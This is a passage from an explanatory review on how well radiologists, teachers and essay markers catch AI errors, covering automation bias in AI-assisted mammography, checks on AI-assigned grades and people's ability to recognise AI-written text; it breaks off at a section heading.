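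Readers cleared more healthy women correctly when they saw the AI's false alarms, which is the opposite of what automation bias would predict. On 14 mammograms of healthy women where the AI marked something, the median reader correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI showed three prompts. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The AI gave those prompts suspicion scores between 10% and 35%, and such low scores may have reassured readers.

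With AI, readers flagged fewer of the cancers the program missed and also fewer of the healthy women it wrongly marked. Both changes would occur if readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session, a change in the criterion *c*. Everyone read without AI first, so the order of the sessions could have contributed to such a shift. Only six mammograms were of healthy women whom the AI also cleared, too few to show whether this happened. The fall of 32 points is still a serious concern, but the absence of an AI mark may not have caused all of it.

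Hall also reports an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who noted that these experienced readers handled false alarms well but not misses. Kim and colleagues' neuroradiologists also handled false alarms well, but that experiment did not test misses. Taib and colleagues did not include inexperienced readers for comparison, and such readers might have overlooked even more of the cancers that the AI missed.

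The advanced residents in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study seem to be a counterexample. They chose the right next step in 88% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was right and in 96% when it gave a cancer too low a risk. Early-stage residents fell from 92% to 48%. But these residents were working from written reports that already described the suspicious findings, so they only had to judge what the findings meant. Taib and colleagues' readers had to find the cancer on the image. Perhaps experience helps people resist wrong AI advice more when they are interpreting evidence they already have than when they are searching for it. If so, experts would be better at catching an AI system's false statements than its omissions. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same readers both tasks.

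Other evidence about AI advice is more favourable. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, another eye-tracking experiment, used mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and found that AI improved radiologists' average ability to tell the two groups apart. In his AuntMinnieEurope column *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane compares Taib and colleagues' result with that of another July 2026 study, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. He thinks the results differ because of who was reading with the AI.

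The choice of cases seems a simpler explanation. Taib and colleagues' 39% applies only to cancers that the AI missed, and they deliberately included many of these. In a study of ordinary performance, the AI will mark most cancers correctly, so its help with those can easily outweigh the harm it does elsewhere.

### Resisting bad advice and gaining from good advice

A much larger experiment, with 140 radiologists, found no reliable link between experience and how much AI helped. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients, some with AI and some without. For each patient, they estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib. With AI, they could also see the program's estimates. The researchers measured how far each radiologist's estimate was from the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

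AI helped some radiologists and hurt others, with average effects ranging from moving a radiologist's answers 1.4 points closer to the reference to moving them 1.3 points further away. Years of experience did not predict who would benefit, nor did specialising in chest imaging or having used AI tools before. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI did not gain reliably more or less from it than others, and they generally remained more accurate with it.

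The researchers found no significant link between radiologists' accuracy without AI and how much they gained from it when they measured the two on separate sets of X-rays. Weaker readers did seem to benefit most when both measurements came from the same X-rays, but lucky and unlucky scores distorted that comparison.

This study measured whether people do better overall, while the smaller studies, in which experience clearly mattered, mostly measured whether people resist wrong advice. That difference may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. A person's overall gain depends on how many of her own mistakes the AI corrects as well as how many of the AI's mistakes she accepts.

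Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI program is right on 90% of 1,000 scans and is equally accurate on the ones people find easy and hard. A novice reads 800 of the scans correctly on her own. She can't tell good advice from bad, so she accepts half of each. She corrects 90 of her mistakes but changes 40 correct readings to wrong ones, for a net gain of 50. An expert reads 900 correctly, and accepts two thirds of the good advice but only a tenth of the bad. She corrects 60 mistakes and changes 9 correct readings to wrong ones, for a net gain of 51. They benefit almost equally, even though the novice is five times as likely to accept wrong advice.

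Bad advice was also rare in the chest X-ray experiment. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' answers improved by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their answers got worse by 16.8 points. But errors that large affected fewer than one in 400 readings, so they changed the overall average by less than 0.05 points. Even if the most experienced radiologists had ignored them all, their average benefit from AI would have been about the same.

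The finding of no link is also less precise than might be expected from the number of radiologists. The researchers divided them into two groups by how much their experience and background predicted they would gain, and the groups' actual gains were nearly equal (0.07 and 0.09 points). Given the margins of error, the true difference could be as large as roughly 0.45 points in either direction. When the researchers divided the radiologists by actual gain, the groups differed by 0.83 points, so experience could still explain a fair part of that difference without the experiment detecting it.

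Smaller studies have often found that less experienced readers gain more from AI, as Kim and colleagues' residents did in finding aneurysms. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, compared experience levels in 13 studies and found this pattern in several. In one experiment with 18 readers, AI brought those with less than five years of experience close to the detection rate of those with ten or more. However, many of the groups in these studies had only one reader, so it is hard to separate the effect of experience from that reader's habits.

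In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists did worse when the AI's probability was too high than when it was too low by the same amount. This may be because any given finding is absent in most patients, so a somewhat low AI estimate can correct a radiologist who is too suspicious. The researchers caution against using this result to draw conclusions about how radiologists think. It does suggest that hospitals can't assume that AI misses are the main danger, or that the more harmful kind of error in breast screening is also the more harmful kind elsewhere.

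### Stated trust and actual decisions

People's stated opinions of AI don't reliably show how they will use it. In Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study, the early-stage residents had less confidence in the AI's wrong estimates than in its right ones, with medians of 3 and 4 out of 5. But when the estimate was wrong, they still chose the wrong next step more than half of the time. The advanced residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1, and they mostly ignored them. Vague doubt was apparently not enough to make the early-stage residents override the AI, perhaps because they had no confident opinion of their own.

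Rainey and colleagues' participants also came to trust the program less during the test. Students' average trust rating fell from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 and radiographers' from 3.9 to 3.2, which is sensible given how poor the program was. Students still reported changing their minds in response to 32.7% of its diagnoses, compared with 19.3% for radiographers.

Experiments that score only an expert's reading of the image can also overstate how much expertise protects patients from unnecessary tests, because an expert may recognise a false alarm and still order the extra scan. False alarms did not change the neuroradiologists' ratings in Kim and colleagues' study, but two radiologists in the study said the legal risk would make them feel obliged to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear about a positive AI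 finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing.

Many of the same readers trusted that the manufacturer had designed the software to catch nearly every aneurysm and worried little about ones it might miss. Several also warned that AI makes people complacent and said that radiologists should deliberately check every artery themselves. Taib and colleagues' results suggest that this warning is sound, but that knowing about the risk may not be enough to avoid it.

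### Scans that the AI marks as normal

Breast screening is a good place to study triage because the programmes are large and nearly all the women are healthy. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study that followed about 460,000 women. In Germany, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, and if either sees something suspicious, they discuss it in a consensus meeting. The study's 119 radiologists could choose for each mammogram whether to use an AI program.

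The program labelled 57% of the mammograms as normal, and radiologists could see this label in their list before opening the images. It also picked out the most suspicious 1.5%, but alerted the radiologist only if she called one of these clear. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider, so she had already formed an opinion when she saw it.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on the mammograms labelled normal, compared with 30 seconds on those with no label or alert. Some of this difference is surely appropriate, because many of the mammograms labelled normal would be easy to read anyway. But the label could also make radiologists less careful. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that such labels "may exploit automation bias", and see this as a possible benefit, because it could stop radiologists from recalling healthy women.

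The program also rated the mammograms that radiologists read without its help, which allows a comparison that Eisemann and colleagues don't discuss.

| Mammograms the AI rated normal | At least one radiologist used AI | Neither used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of women | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed in a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (about 1 in 7,700) | 25 (about 1 in 4,300) |

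Among women whose mammograms the AI labelled normal, radiologists with AI found cancer only a little more than half as often as radiologists without it. This is consistent with the label making them miss cancers, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 15. The women were also not randomly assigned, and some radiologists used the AI viewer mainly to get through the normal-labelled mammograms quickly. Radiologists with AI sent just as many of these women to a consensus meeting, so they were evidently not clearing everyone automatically. The comparison is a reason to test in a randomised trial whether the label makes radiologists miss cancers.

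The 20 cancers show that radiologists can sometimes catch what the AI misses, but not how often. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many cancers in this group both the radiologists and the AI missed, and those are found only over the following years. It would also be hard for anyone to stay alert on this task. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each normal-labelled mammogram, so a single reader would need about 84 hours to come across each of these cancers. The low-prevalence effect should be strongest here, because triage concentrates the healthy women in one group.

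Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal. Compared with screening without AI, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher, almost the same as the 17.6% increase they actually found, and there would have been 15% fewer recalls. By this measure, having people read those mammograms contributed very little, though it found some cancers and so mattered greatly to those women.

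The AI's checks on the radiologists found more. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts after calling a mammogram clear and changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led them to find 204 cancers, about 12% of all those found in the AI group. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and it will take a few years of follow-up to learn whether those rejections were correct or missed cancers. The alerts show that AI can be a valuable second opinion, but until then they provide little evidence of how well radiologists catch the AI's errors.

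Results from Norway suggest that AI and radiologists tend to miss different cancers. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* describes 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening in one county. An AI program later gave 880 of them its highest risk score of 10, but rated 26 as low risk. It also gave the highest score to 122 of 305 cancers that doctors had found only between screenings. Radiologists using the AI might not have found all 122, because they might have dismissed some of its marks. But the results explain why adding AI can improve a screening programme even if the AI misses some cancers that people used to find.

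### Programme results and individual readers

The strongest evidence on triage comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, a program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one read the rest. Radiologists could see the scores and, on riskier mammograms, marks around suspicious areas.

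Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them doesn't prove that the screening is better. This is a particular concern for early growths still confined to the milk ducts, which made up more than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM.

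A better test is the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final MASAI results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but AI is unlikely to have increased the rate by more than about 18%. Screening detected 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

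This is good evidence that women are at least as safe in a programme that uses AI in this way. It doesn't show that radiologists catch the cancers the AI misses as well as they would have without AI. The programme's results depend on the AI's scores, the marks, the first reading and, for the highest-risk mammograms, a second reading, so an improvement in one part can hide a decline in another.

The MASAI results are compatible with a loss like the one Taib and colleagues found, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 women in a screening programme have cancer, and the AI marks 90 of the cancers and misses 10. Without AI, the radiologists find 67 of the 90 and 7 of the 10, for a total of 74. With AI, they find 77 of the 90, because the marks help, but only 4 of the 10. The total rises to 81, an increase close to the one in MASAI, even though the radiologists now miss most of the cancers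 that the AI missed.

Whether this matters depends on the radiologist's role. If her role is to help the programme find as many cancers as possible, the arrangement is working well. But a hospital may also rely on her to catch what the AI misses if it gets worse, for example after a software update or a change of mammography machine. The overall detection rate would then be a misleading measure of her value, because most of the cancers it counts are ones the AI marked correctly. The hospital would need to know how many of the cancers missed by the AI she finds, and ordinary screening produces few such cases. In the Norwegian data, only 26 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found received a low-risk score.

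## Marking essays and checking AI-assigned grades

How well experts check AI work is harder to measure in marking than in the other three fields, because no later test shows what grade an essay deserved. In radiology, by contrast, a doctor who clears a mammogram may later learn that the woman had cancer.

Teachers now have to judge the quality of essays that students may have written with AI, and they often want to know who wrote them. They also have to check grades that AI has given, deciding whether each grade fits the work and whether to change it.

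### Marks without an answer key

Experienced markers often disagree. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, cite research on British psychology degrees in which two people marked the same work. The correlation between their marks ranged from 0.47 in one compulsory unit to 0.93 in another. If two markers are equally generous, their marks have a standard deviation of 11 points out of 100, and the correlation between them is 0.7, their marks will differ by about 7 points on average. So if a teacher would have given an essay 65 and the AI gave it 58, the gap may reflect an AI error or an ordinary difference of opinion.

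Corsi and colleagues had three AI models from early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The AI marks differed from the human marks by about 5 to 9 points on average, depending on the model and the university, which is roughly as much as two human markers might differ. But the AI marks were clustered closer to the middle of the scale. On average, the AI gave 11.6 points more than people did to work that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 points less to work that people had marked 70 or above.

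Some of this bunching would happen with a second human marker too. An essay with a very high mark has often had a generous marker, so a second marker will tend to place it closer to the average. If the two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.7 and the same spread, essays 10 points apart on the first marking would be about 7 points apart on the second. The AI's marks for such essays were only 2.5 to 3 points apart, so this effect can't explain all of the bunching.

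The lack of an answer key also makes it hard to tell whether different AI models make the same mistakes. The three models' marks were all higher or all lower than the human mark for 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Corsi and colleagues conclude that the models share their errors, and that agreement between them is no sign that they are right. However, if a human marker was too harsh, three good AI markers would also all give higher marks than she did. Each assignment had only one official human mark, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

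Some independent evidence suggests that the AI marks had a fault of their own, in that the models may reward polished writing more than people do. The three models' averaged marks were correlated with 20 of 33 measured features of the text, such as vocabulary and readability, while the human marks were correlated with only five. However, averaging would strengthen such correlations anyway by removing noise, and the pattern didn't hold at one of the universities.

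A teacher can't assume that AI is generous or strict, either. All three models marked lower than people on average at every university in that study, but Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports research that found the opposite. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the AI's marks for handwritten university exams were also slightly higher than a human grader's, by 0.68 marks, although the two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.97.

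### Recognising AI essays

Whether AI wrote an essay has a right answer, but experience helped teachers surprisingly little in finding it in early tests. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, mixed ChatGPT texts with student essays and found that neither 89 novice teachers nor 200 experienced ones could pick out the ChatGPT texts. Both groups were overconfident, though there were some signs that the experienced teachers judged more accurately. According to *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), the experienced teachers did slightly better on high-quality texts but couldn't classify weaker ones correctly, perhaps because they didn't expect AI to write badly on request.

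Teachers did better in an experiment in San Diego, where they saw one student essay and one ChatGPT essay side by side. The 69 high school teachers identified the AI essay about 70% of the time and the 140 students 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* reports that even teachers who had taught English found the task hard. Teachers did worse when the student's essay was especially well written, and many said they had guessed that the better essay was ChatGPT's, which put good students at some risk of a false accusation.

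Both experiments used early versions of ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. In a more recent study, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), five admissions officers at an American master's programme each rated up to 100 essays from real applications. A commercial detector classified about half of the essays as mainly AI-written. In a random pair of one AI essay and one human essay, the AI essay would have the higher suspicion rating about 70% of the time. That is close to the San Diego teachers' score, though the two studies used different people and essays. According to the detector, humans wrote about a third of the essays that the officers leaned towards calling AI-written.

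Other groups have done much better or worse. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such tests, lists 60 trainee teachers who were right 49.9% of the time and 17 medical school admissions readers who were right 56% of the time. Two readers for a physical therapy programme scored 97% and 99%. We can't tell whether the physical therapy readers were unusually skilled or had an easy set, because the groups are so small and the texts so varied. People who often use AI for their own writing also tend to do well, which suggests that marking experience may be the wrong kind of experience for this task.

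Suspecting AI use can also affect the mark. Isley and colleagues found that officers rated essays lower when they thought AI had written them, even after adjusting for automated measures of quality and for whether AI had actually written them. The programme prohibited AI, so some officers may have meant to penalise its use. But they were supposed to be rating quality, and their suspicions were often wrong.

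An experiment with made-up AI detection reports shows how large this effect can be. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese course paper with one of four versions of a report. Each version put the AI content at either 7% or 87%, and either highlighted four formulaic sentences in red or left them unhighlighted.

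| Detection report | Average mark out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 7% AI, no highlighting | 73.3 |
| 7% AI, red highlighting | 71.9 |
| 87% AI, no highlighting | 60.6 |
| 87% AI, red highlighting | 51.6 |

A lower rating for originality may be fair if a machine probably wrote the paper, but the teachers also gave lower ratings for language and logical structure, which were identical in all four groups. Du and colleagues used only one paper and an extreme contrast between the reports, so the 22-point drop is probably larger than usual. They didn't test whether more experienced teachers resisted the report better, and only 16 of the teachers had used detection or plagiarism software of this kind before.

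### Weak arguments and invented sources

A teacher who correctly suspects that AI wrote an essay may still miss what is wrong with it. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted ChatGPT's exam answers for normal marking by academics who did not know about the test. The answers got marks as good as or better than students' marks, according to *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*. We can't tell from the marks alone whether the answers were good or whether fluent writing hid their faults.

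Fluent writing has probably become a worse guide to good thinking. Isley and colleagues used an AI model to score nearly six years of admissions essays and found that grammar, style and clarity improved sharply after ChatGPT's release, while substance, such as how well applicants answered the question, improved less. An experienced marker may have reasonably learned that students who write clearly have usually understood the material. Relying on this will mislead her more often if students can get clear writing from AI.

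A marker has to look up sources or know the literature to detect invented ones, because careful reading alone won't reveal them. Early versions of ChatGPT often made up plausible references, and web search has made this less common. But as the maritime lawsuit showed, a real source can still come with an invented quotation, so the marker has to check the quotations as well as whether the source exists.

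Marking experience also can't replace knowledge of the subject. In Dong and colleagues' experiment on AI ratings of teaching videos, one video about cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 reviewers had teaching experience, and all initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One said they didn't know enough about the subject to judge it. The AI system flagged the mistake. This is only one example, and it involved a video rather than an AI-written essay, but a history teacher marking an essay on an unfamiliar period could easily be in the same position.

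None of these results shows how often markers catch weak arguments or invented sources in AI essays. To measure this, researchers could take matched essays by students and AI, plant a nonexistent source or a conclusion that doesn't follow, and ask experienced and novice markers to point out specific faults. The test would work even if markers disagreed about grades, because they should still be able to agree that a cited article doesn't exist.

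### Correcting a wrong grade

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) got around the lack of an answer key by making the right grade obvious. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's five answers to an exercise, a list of the correct ones, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, the student had four correct answers and deserved an 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh. For the others, the student had one correct answer and deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked each teacher what grade they would give.

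| Proposed grade | Average error left, "colleague" label | Average error left, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 3 points too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers left a larger error in the harsh grade when they thought it came from AI. The reported increase of 22% is adjusted for differences between the teachers, and the unadjusted increase is about 14%. For the lenient grade, thinking it came from AI made no significant difference.

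The AI label matters less here than how poorly teachers corrected the grades under either label. The proposed grades were off by 3 points, and on average about half or more of that error remained in every group, although teachers only had to count the correct answers. The averages contradict a statement in the paper that teachers "fully close the gap" on lenient AI grades. Some teachers may have disagreed with the simple scoring rule, since their comments mentioned illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances as reasons to adjust a grade. The effect of the label remained when the researchers repeated the analysis with the fair grade set a point higher or lower.

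The teachers had about 20 years of experience on average, so most had learned to mark long before generative AI. The effect of the AI label did not differ significantly between more and less experienced teachers, which is some evidence that long experience doesn't protect people from deferring to AI. It is only weak evidence about whether experienced teachers are better at finding errors, because the list already covered the part of the job that requires expertise. The comparison also measures how much the label changed teachers' grades, not whether experienced teachers graded more fairly overall.

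The label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, and no clear effect among the rest. Megalokonomou told The Educator, in *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. The data don't establish this, because an effect can be clear in one group and unclear in another even when it is the same in both. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons.

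It is also unclear why teachers deferred more to harsh AI grades. Goulas and colleagues suggest that strict graders seem more competent. But they write in one place that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, and in another that the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have used them to justify their choice.

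A registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, is closer to ordinary marking, where essays don't come with a list of correct answers. Teachers mark a handwritten script, some with an AI assistant that the researchers designed to be either fair or harsh. The trial could show whether harsh advice has more influence when teachers have to judge the answers themselves.

### Checking a pile of AI grades

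A teacher may have to check a whole class's grades without enough time to read everything. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave this task to 12 people who had graded work in computer science or psychology. They had 20 minutes to check the points that OpenAI's o4-mini had given to 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. None of the participants had used AI support for grading before.

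Most of them started by regrading every answer and comparing their grade with the AI's. They soon found they couldn't finish, and described the work as inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers made them fall back on "old habits of grading exams". Their expertise carried over, but as a way of grading that took more time than they had.

Regrading still has an advantage, because a marker who decides on a grade before looking at the AI's can't be swayed by it. A teacher who can't regrade everything could regrade a sample. Faas and colleagues didn't count how many wrong grades participants found, so their workshops can't show whether the quicker methods were better at catching errors.

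After reflecting, some participants proposed concentrating on answers with zero or full points, where they expected the AI to do worse. Others wanted to check students who had narrowly failed. Both ideas are sensible for short exam answers, but checking the top and bottom grades could fail badly with essays. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the AI gave middling marks to much of the best and worst work, so a teacher who checked only its highest and lowest marks would miss an excellent essay that it had given 61.

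Several participants also wanted confidence scores for the AI's grades, so that they could check the least certain ones first. Corsi and colleagues asked their three models for such scores and found them uninformative. Checking a random sample is probably safer until someone has tested a system's confidence scores on similar work.

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) reports that many teachers described supervising AI feedback as an essential and even empowering part of their role. They could use the feedback as a first draft and add what they knew about the class. But one mathematics teacher said that if the output wasn't good enough, "I have to re-do it anyway".

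### Noticing an error and acting on it

A reviewer can notice that an AI grade looks wrong and still leave it in place. Dong and colleagues tried to measure both whether reviewers noticed errors and whether they corrected them. Reviewers first scored each teaching video themselves, from 1 to 5 on ten qualities. They then saw the AI's scores, which included planted errors, and could both disagree with those scores and change their own.

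Reviewers disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct AI scores, a *d′* of about 1.1. They could partly tell correct scores from wrong ones, but they missed more than half of the errors. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. This differs from the pattern among the Greek teachers, who deferred to harsh AI grades but left smaller errors in them than in lenient ones. The experiment had no novice group, so it can't show whether teaching experience helped.

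Reviewers changed their own scores in only 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of cases where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without revising their own rating. But the low revision rate isn't evidence that reviewers failed to act, because leaving a score unchanged was often correct. For example, a reviewer who had correctly given a video a 4 and then saw a planted score of 2 should disagree with the AI and keep her 4.

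The gap matters when the AI's grade will stand unless somebody changes it. The Greek experiment came closer to that situation, but it recorded only the final grades. A teacher who left the grade at 5 may have missed the error, or noticed it and assumed the grader had a reason. An experiment could distinguish these two cases by asking teachers whether the proposed grade is wrong before asking what grade they would give.

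A marker might notice an error and not correct it for several reasons. One participant in Faas and colleagues' workshops had looked for answers with too many points and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another preferred to look for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, because "too many points do not hurt the student". Markers like these could be very good at spotting generous grades but leave most of them unchanged, so a researcher who counted only changed grades would underestimate their skill.

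Lack of proof is another reason markers may not act on their doubts. The Star's *Study* (2024) reported that 94% of the AI-written exam answers at the University of Reading went undetected. But that figure is based on what markers reported, so it may include answers they suspected but couldn't prove were AI-written. A marker who wants to raise an essay from 58 to 65 has a similar problem, because she can't show that 65 is the true mark. The radiologists who felt obliged to follow up AI findings they doubted also worried about having to justify themselves.

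Markers are sometimes right not to overrule the AI. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, medical teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking each required, and could consult an AI's classification. When the teachers disagreed with the AI, they were right only 29.4% of the time, which the paper describes as a sign of overconfidence.

However, such a low figure can arise without overconfidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a teacher is right on 80, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 questions, and the teacher will be right on 8 of those, or 31%. She is usually wrong when they disagree because the AI is more accurate. Overruling it every time they disagreed would therefore make the results worse, though she would have to overrule it sometimes to correct the 8 errors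 she could catch.

One of the workshop groups designed a screen that separated finding errors from fixing them. With a similar system, a teacher who doubts an AI-assigned grade could flag it without having to change it or prove it wrong. A second marker could then grade the essay without seeing either the AI's mark or the teacher's.

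## Does experience with AI help more than knowledge of the field?

A lawyer with 30 years of practice who has never used a chatbot may not know that chatbots can attach invented quotations to real cases. One could therefore argue that reviewers of AI work mainly need to know how AI fails, which a career spent on human work can't have taught them. If so, a company might do better to choose a reviewer who uses AI often but knows the field only moderately well.

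There is some support for both sides. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, found that experts helping to develop AI systems often struggled because they understood little about AI. They began to grasp how one language model can score another's answers only after they saw sample scores with explanations. But *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a review of the skills researchers need, found that the one that came up most often was enough subject expertise to oversee what the AI produces. Both sources show what people find difficult or think important, but neither counts the errors anyone caught, so they don't show who checks better.

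### Recognising AI text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, report the most striking result in favour of AI experience. They showed nine people 60 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by GPT-4o, and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. The participants received no training or feedback.

| Participants | People | AI articles recognised | Human articles wrongly called AI |
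|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users of AI for writing | 5 | 92.7% | 3.3% |
| Everyone else | 4 | 56.7% | 52.5% |

These rates give a *d′* of about 3.3 for the frequent users and 0.1 for the others, who were nevertheless almost as confident. The others treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and expected people to write more grammatically than AI does. The frequent users knew which words AI overuses, and that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does. (A table in the paper gives slightly different false alarm rates, but the 3.3% used here matches the five people's individual scores.)

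The groups are very small, and the researchers chose the frequent users partly for their scores. One of the first five participants did very well, so the researchers recruited ten more people with a similar background in editing AI text. They kept the four who passed two tests, the second of which was the 60 articles. This selection probably raised the 92.7% somewhat, but the same five people had similar results on new articles, recognising 94% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although their average false alarm rate rose to 10%.

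Six of the ten recruits did not qualify. The first test was hard, because it required four correct answers on five articles that most of the original participants had got wrong. Someone who is right about such articles 80% of the time would still fail about one time in four. Even so, the study shows only that some people who edit AI text can recognise it very reliably.

Of the four people in the weaker group, three worked with words (one as a writer, one in transcription and editing, and one as an English tutor and copywriter) but had seldom or never used AI. The fourth used AI every day but worked in finance and didn't use it for writing. The five successful participants all used AI at least weekly and worked as editors, writers or language teachers. Recognizing AI-generated text may take both kinds of experience, but one finance worker is too few to tell, and Russell and colleagues give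 only an average for the weaker group.

Recognising AI text is also a different skill from finding its mistakes, and the researchers did not study factual accuracy. But the two skills may partly overlap. More than a fifth of the successful participants' explanations mentioned quotations, and one person noticed that everyone quoted in an article spoke the same way. A lawyer who noticed such patterns might have become suspicious of the invented quotations in the maritime case.

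### Frequent use and feedback

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* reports a larger experiment, in which people who often used language models were not detectably better at telling human writing from AI writing. In the experiment, 254 Czech speakers, most of them young, read 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. They tried to pick the passage in each pair that a person had written, rather than GPT-4o.

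Feedback after each pair did help. Participants who received it averaged 65.1% correct, compared with 55.4% for those who learned their results only at the end, and only the first group improved during the task. Most participants found the AI passages easier to read but assumed that the more readable passage was the human one. Immediate feedback partly corrected this assumption. Without it, participants were right less than half the time when they were most confident.

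The finding on frequent use is less certain than it seems. Participants rated their use of AI on an eight-point scale, and the margin of error was small for each step but adds up over all seven. In the group without feedback, the experiment could not rule out that the heaviest users' odds of a correct answer were more than double, or less than half, those of people who never used AI. Still, a study listed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* also found no significant effect of using AI tools, working in the media or having editing experience among 104 adults judging realistic images.

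Knowing the field doesn't seem to help people recognise AI text much either. According to the same review, 20 experienced oral surgeons judging whether a person or AI wrote manuscripts in their specialty were right 54% of the time, and 63 German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts. Teachers' failure to spot early ChatGPT essays fits this pattern.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, appear to disagree. Their participants rated how likely it was that a person or a machine had written each news text. Those who called themselves familiar with fake news were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35), which the researchers attribute to domain expertise. But machines had written about 98% of the texts, so anyone inclined to suspect a machine would score well. Familiarity with fake news may make people more suspicious, which would change the criterion *c* rather than their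 skill. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The paper states that 1,054 people each rated at least five texts, which would give more than 5,000 ratings, but it reports only 2,318.

The kind of exposure people had to AI text may explain why Russell and colleagues' participants did so well when frequent users in the Czech experiment did not. People who edit AI drafts for a living read them closely, know that an AI wrote them and have to notice what is wrong with them, while people who ask a chatbot for recipes may see just as much AI text but have no reason to study it. Feedback after each pair gave the Czech participants a short version of the editors' experience by letting them connect what they had just read with who wrote it.

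This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither study assigned people to edit AI text. Text length could also explain part of the difference, because Russell and colleagues' articles were about seven times as long. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 people who research or work with language models judged texts in their native languages. They averaged 87.6% accuracy across 16 collections, but only about 50% on Arabic tweets and on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. The study had no lay participants for comparison, so it can't show how much the judges' experience with AI helped.

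Short training can also help. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that 30 minutes of training with examples raised analysts' accuracy at telling real images from AI-generated ones by 9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from real images, which analysts mistook for AI-generated ones 14 points less often. The 4-point gain on AI images could easily be chance. Like the Czech participants, the analysts may have benefited mainly from giving up mistaken ideas about what AI output looks like. Training doesn't always achieve this much. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which guidelines and examples raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to only 55%.

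### Finding errors

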